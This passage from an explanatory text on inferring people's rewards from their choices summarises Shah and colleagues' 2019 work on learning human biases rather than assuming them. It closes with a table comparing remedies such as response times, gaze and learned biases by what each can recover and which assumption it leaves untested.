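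The simulations are weaker evidence than the human data, because a model has an advantage when the simulated people choose much as it assumes. Better predictions of human choices are a good reason to prefer the model, but the observer still relies on the cognitive theory to distinguish behaviour caused by limited calculation from behaviour that reflects what the person wants.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) try to avoid choosing a theory in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They train a neural network to imitate how a person plans, including her biases, and use it to infer her rewards. Since choices alone can't separate a planner from a reward, they assume that the person plans the same way across many tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the biases there, or that the person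 is close enough to optimal that the network can start by imitating an optimal planner. Using tasks with known rewards resembles Köszegi and Rabin's proposal to look for mistakes where it is obvious what someone wants.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with biases such as caring too little about the future. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less well than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the estimates much more than learning the bias helped. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers will need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

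The table lists what each remedy can recover and an assumption that the added evidence doesn't itself test.

| Remedy | What it can recover | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | The better option despite lopsided noise, and some information about the size of the gap | Larger utility differences lead to faster choices |
| Gaze | A bias towards the option that gets more attention | Looking influences the choice, not the reverse |
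| Gambles with stated odds | Utility differences, up to scale | The person maximises expected utility |
| Two anchor questions | The average and spread of each answer's utility | Everyone uses the same thresholds, and utilities are normally distributed |
| Several judges | Ratios of their rationalities | They share one utility function |
| Decisions under uncertainty | The relative cost of two kinds of mistake | The observer knows the probabilities as the decision-maker sees them |
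| Cognitive model of choice | Utilities corrected for the limits in the model | People form and combine impressions as the model describes |
| Learned biases | The person's way of planning and her rewards | Her biases are the same across tasks, and she is nearly optimal or some rewards are known |
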